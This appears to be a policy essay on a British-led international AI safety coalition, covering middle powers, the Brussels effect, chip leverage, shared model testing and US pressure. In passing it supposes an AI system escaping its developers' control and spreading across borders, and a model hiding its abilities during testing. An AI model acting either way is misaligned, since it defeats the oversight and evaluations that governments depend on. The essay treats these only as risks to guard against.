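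In November 2025, G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that covered AI, even though the United States took no part, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* pointed out. But the declaration was about inclusive and sustainable development and required little of anyone. The same governments may be much less willing to defy Washington over rules for American companies.

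British officials seem to know this. One senior figure told Politico that Britain needed something close to a "coalition of the willing". On 4 December, The National described this as the government's aim.

### Other plans for a coalition

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work with other middle powers on AI security. Tests of Anthropic's Mythos model by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made many countries "extremely interested" in learning from it, she said in ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. She added that this should not weaken relations with the United States. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports that more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, backed the call Norway and Finland made in September for international control of AI.

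AI companies have proposed a coalition led by Washington. Amodei and Hassabis made the case to G7 leaders in France in June, and Altman suggested a forum to agree on testing standards, according to Ground News' *CEOs of Anthropic and Google DeepMind Call for U.S.-Led AI Coalition*. Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which cannot make law. The meeting took place days after the US government had forced Fable 5 offline. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* described Washington's readiness to act alone as an obstacle, and other governments seem to have little reason to choose a leader that had just cut off their access to a model.

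Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a coalition with a different purpose, which is to keep enough capacity among its members that they don't become too dependent on American or Chinese suppliers, especially in hospitals, power grids and other critical services. Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would pool computing power, data and testing, and members would get access in return for contributing. Their governments would also commit to buying AI from one another's companies.

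This matters for safety because a government with another supplier loses less by blocking a dangerous American model. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". But the plan Brookings proposes would cost several hundred billion dollars, and the EU's first large computing centres under its current programme won't open until about mid-2028. Even Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings suggests building on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Washington could restrict. So the plan can't give Burnham much bargaining power by November 2027.

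### When the least careful developer decides

The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) why some international problems are easier to solve with a partial coalition than others. He studied global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to provide them. What matters is how countries' efforts combine:

- Slowing climate change depends on total effort, since a tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in France helps as much as a tonne avoided in China.
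- Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because the virus could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it.
- Deflecting an asteroid needs a single successful effort, which would protect everyone.

Preventing everyday misuse of AI depends mostly on developers' combined effort, so a coalition can do some good even if some governments don't join. If half of all developers stop their chatbots from writing scams, there should be fewer scams, although some criminals will switch to other chatbots.

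Preventing the release of dangerous open-weight models is more like eradicating smallpox, where one country's failure puts the others at risk. If one developer releases a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon, anyone can copy it, however careful other developers are. One careless laboratory could also endanger other countries if an AI system escaped its control and could spread across borders.

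A coalition that leaves out some developers can still reduce risk, even the risk of losing control of AI, as long as it includes laboratories advanced enough to be dangerous. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous accident in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident is about 18 per cent. If a coalition made five of them perfectly safe, that chance would fall to just under 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the benefit would shrink if the other five took more risks or gained ground because their rivals had slowed down.

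Better testing methods developed in one country can help all the others. If one institute finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, it can publish the method for every government to use. Britain and its partners can do this work without American permission, though they need access to advanced models to check whether the method works.

### How many models would the rules cover?

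Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks "notable" AI models, roughly those with a large impact on the field. Data Party THU, in *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, gives its counts for 2025 as 50 from the United States, 31 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and Britain. A coalition of South Korea, Canada, France and Britain that regulated only its own developers would therefore cover eight of the 89 models, or about 9 per cent.

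Accounts of the index differ, but the differences hardly affect the coalition's share. The Next Web (2026) puts China at 30, and the article by Lee and Hedlin in Delo puts the United States at 59. Brookings, citing South Korea's science ministry, gives 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. If Canada, France and Britain still have one each, the coalition has 11 of the 105 on those figures, or about 10 per cent.

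A rule for anyone selling in the EU would reach much further. OpenAI released 19 of the 89 models, Google 12 and Anthropic seven, according to Data Party THU. The table shows how far the rule would reach if it covered these companies too.

| Developers the rule covers | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Those based in Britain, Canada, France and South Korea | 8 | 9% |
| The same, plus OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 46 | 52% |
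| The same four countries, plus all American developers | 58 | 65% |
| All developers, including Chinese ones | 89 | 100% |

Suppose every model causes the same amount of harm through misuse and the rule halves the harm from each model it covers. Covering only the coalition's own developers would cut total harm by less than 5 per cent, while also covering the three American companies would cut it by about 26 per cent. Persuading those three companies to follow the rule would therefore reduce harm far more than persuading a dozen more governments that have no frontier developers.

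The counts are a rough guide because they measure models rather than developers, and many notable models are far behind the frontier. Brookings notes that South Korea's models don't match the best American and Chinese ones, so the coalition's share of true frontier models is probably below 9 per cent. The index also appears to count Google's models as American, although Google DeepMind is based in London. Counting all 12 as British would raise the coalition's share to 22 per cent, but that would overstate it because much of Google's AI work takes place in America.

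The higher percentages also assume that companies sell all these models in Europe, but a company can launch a model elsewhere first or keep it for its own research. A rule based on sales is weakest for models used inside a company, which is where recursive self-improvement would begin.

### What access to the European market can buy

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow worldwide. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she gives five conditions for it. The EU must have a large market, capable regulators and the will to set strict rules. It must also regulate something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make a separate version of their products for Europe.

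The AI Act clearly meets the conditions on market size and on sales that can't move elsewhere. Regulatory capacity is more doubtful because the Commission's AI safety unit is so small. Whether companies make a separate European version depends on what the law requires. Testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge can benefit the whole world, because the company sells the same model in America. A company can more easily limit a filter on the model's answers to Europeans, and it can vary the launch date by country more easily still.

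The evidence from AI is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, but they had already made similar promises in Seoul, so the code is not the only reason they have safety frameworks. In two other cases, companies treated Europe separately. When Italy blocked ChatGPT over privacy in 2023, OpenAI got the ban lifted partly by adding an age check for Italian users. In 2024, Meta did not license its Llama 3.2 models that process images to companies based in the EU.

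Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), tentatively expected parts of the AI Act to influence companies and laws abroad. They thought companies were especially likely to apply the rules for high-risk uses worldwide, but the EU has since postponed those rules. Brookings also accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. So the Brussels effect is real, but nobody has yet shown that it makes a frontier developer test a model more thoroughly for American users.

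Market access could also give countries a reason to join. Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, succeeded partly because members restricted trade with countries outside it. Members of the Compact could similarly allow only frontier models that met its standards into their markets. But the United States supported the Montreal Protocol, and Europe depends far more on American AI than it did on foreign refrigerants.

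The United States would probably respond with tariffs. In August 2025 Trump threatened both tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The EU is large enough to withstand some of that pressure, but Britain or South Korea would find it much harder. A shared standard would help only if its members also agreed to support whichever one Washington punished first.

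### Chips, testers and public contracts

In theory, the chip supply chain gives a coalition a lot of power. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. Japan and South Korea provide materials and memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*.

Using this power to enforce safety rules would be clumsy and expensive. A memory maker can't easily tell which laboratory will end up with its product, and cutting off American customers would hurt the coalition's own industry. The National reports that a new American measure to limit China's access to chips is already meeting opposition in the Netherlands, where ASML is based. If the Dutch government resists that restriction, it is unlikely to volunteer for another on chip equipment. Brookings advises against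 using these positions as leverage at all, because doing so would invite a confrontation.

Washington also has more leverage in such a confrontation. American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. The administration could attach conditions to exports of AI chips, tighten the terms on which foreigners rent American computing power, or use its national security powers to put tariffs on semiconductors. Kendall's case for working with middle powers faced the same imbalance, because five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

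Testing expertise is a better way to influence companies, because a developer that sells in 20 countries would rather pass one respected test than 20 different ones. If coalition members all accepted AISI's results, the company would save time and each government would learn more than it could alone. Smaller institutes could specialise, as Singapore has done with tests in several languages.

But AISI can't share access that belongs to the companies. Washington could also interfere by barring foreigners from using a model, as it did with Fable 5 in June, or by telling developers that a test at CAISI is enough. Either would seriously harm AISI, and coalition members have no good substitute for examining the models.

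Public contracts are the least developed means of setting safety standards. EU public authorities spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, services and works, or 13.6 per cent of the EU's economy, according to Brookings. Very little of that has gone directly to AI. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in Britain. American private investment in AI was 77 times that European total in 2025 alone.

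A threat to withhold that business would not have worried a frontier developer. But the amounts are growing quickly, and such a count could miss the AI that many offices and hospitals now get inside ordinary software. Governments can also write safety conditions into contracts without passing a law on frontier AI. For example, a health service could refuse to buy tools built on a model that no independent body had tested.

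Washington could call such conditions disguised protectionism and shut European companies out of American federal contracts in return. International procurement rules do limit discrimination against some foreign suppliers. A condition that applied equally to Mistral and OpenAI would be much easier to defend than one that favoured European products. This is a reason to keep safety rules separate from Brookings's "buy from each other" plan.

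The United States could also press governments to stay out of the coalition. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters in August, to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. In it, officials wrote that countries in Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The apparent target was China's new AI organisation, but the wording could cover a British one. Reuters couldn't establish whether the State Department would send the letter. Japan, South Korea and the EU are all in Pax Silica, so Britain's most useful partners would have the most to lose if the administration enforced this restriction.

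### Where the Compact could end up

The most likely result by the end of 2027 is a set of standards that the leading companies follow voluntarily, at least in part. They already do some of what Burnham is asking, and most of them want to be seen as responsible. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the Buckingham Palace launch of the Dumfries House Principles, AI guidelines promoted by King Charles. The National noted that the guidelines aren't meant to shape future regulation, which made them easy to support. Companies will probably accept common test methods and faster incident reports. It would be much harder to get them to follow a standard that required them to delay a profitable model while a rival went ahead.

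Washington might also adopt the standards later. Although Trump opposes global governance of AI, his administration has objected less to technical standards than to other international work. The companies that signed the White House Accord are due to set minimum internal standards by the end of January, and their auditors will need something to measure them against. If AISI publishes good standards in December, American companies could use them at home without Trump agreeing to anything in Manchester. A future president or Congress could then turn practices that companies already followed into rules. That would take longer than Burnham wants, and the companies could adopt only the easy parts.

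The third possibility is a coalition with many members and little influence over frontier developers. Andrew Marr expects something like this in *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, because Trump isn't interested and a deal would also need China. Chatham House (2026) argues that the political economy of AI makes global coordination close to impossible for now. Both are probably right about a binding global agreement. The more modest form of the Compact would also fail if companies withheld their models from AISI and European governments decided it was not worth the tariffs.

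The European Commission's decisions may matter more than the wording agreed in Manchester. Companies can already show that they comply with the AI Act in ways other than signing the EU's code of practice. If the Commission accepted AISI's standards as evidence of compliance, a company that ignored them would have to show that it complied some other way or risk a fine. Britain would gain legal backing for its standards in 27 countries without a G20 vote, and Trump could not veto the arrangement. Neither side has announced such a plan, however, and the Commission may not want to rely on standards written by a country that left the EU.
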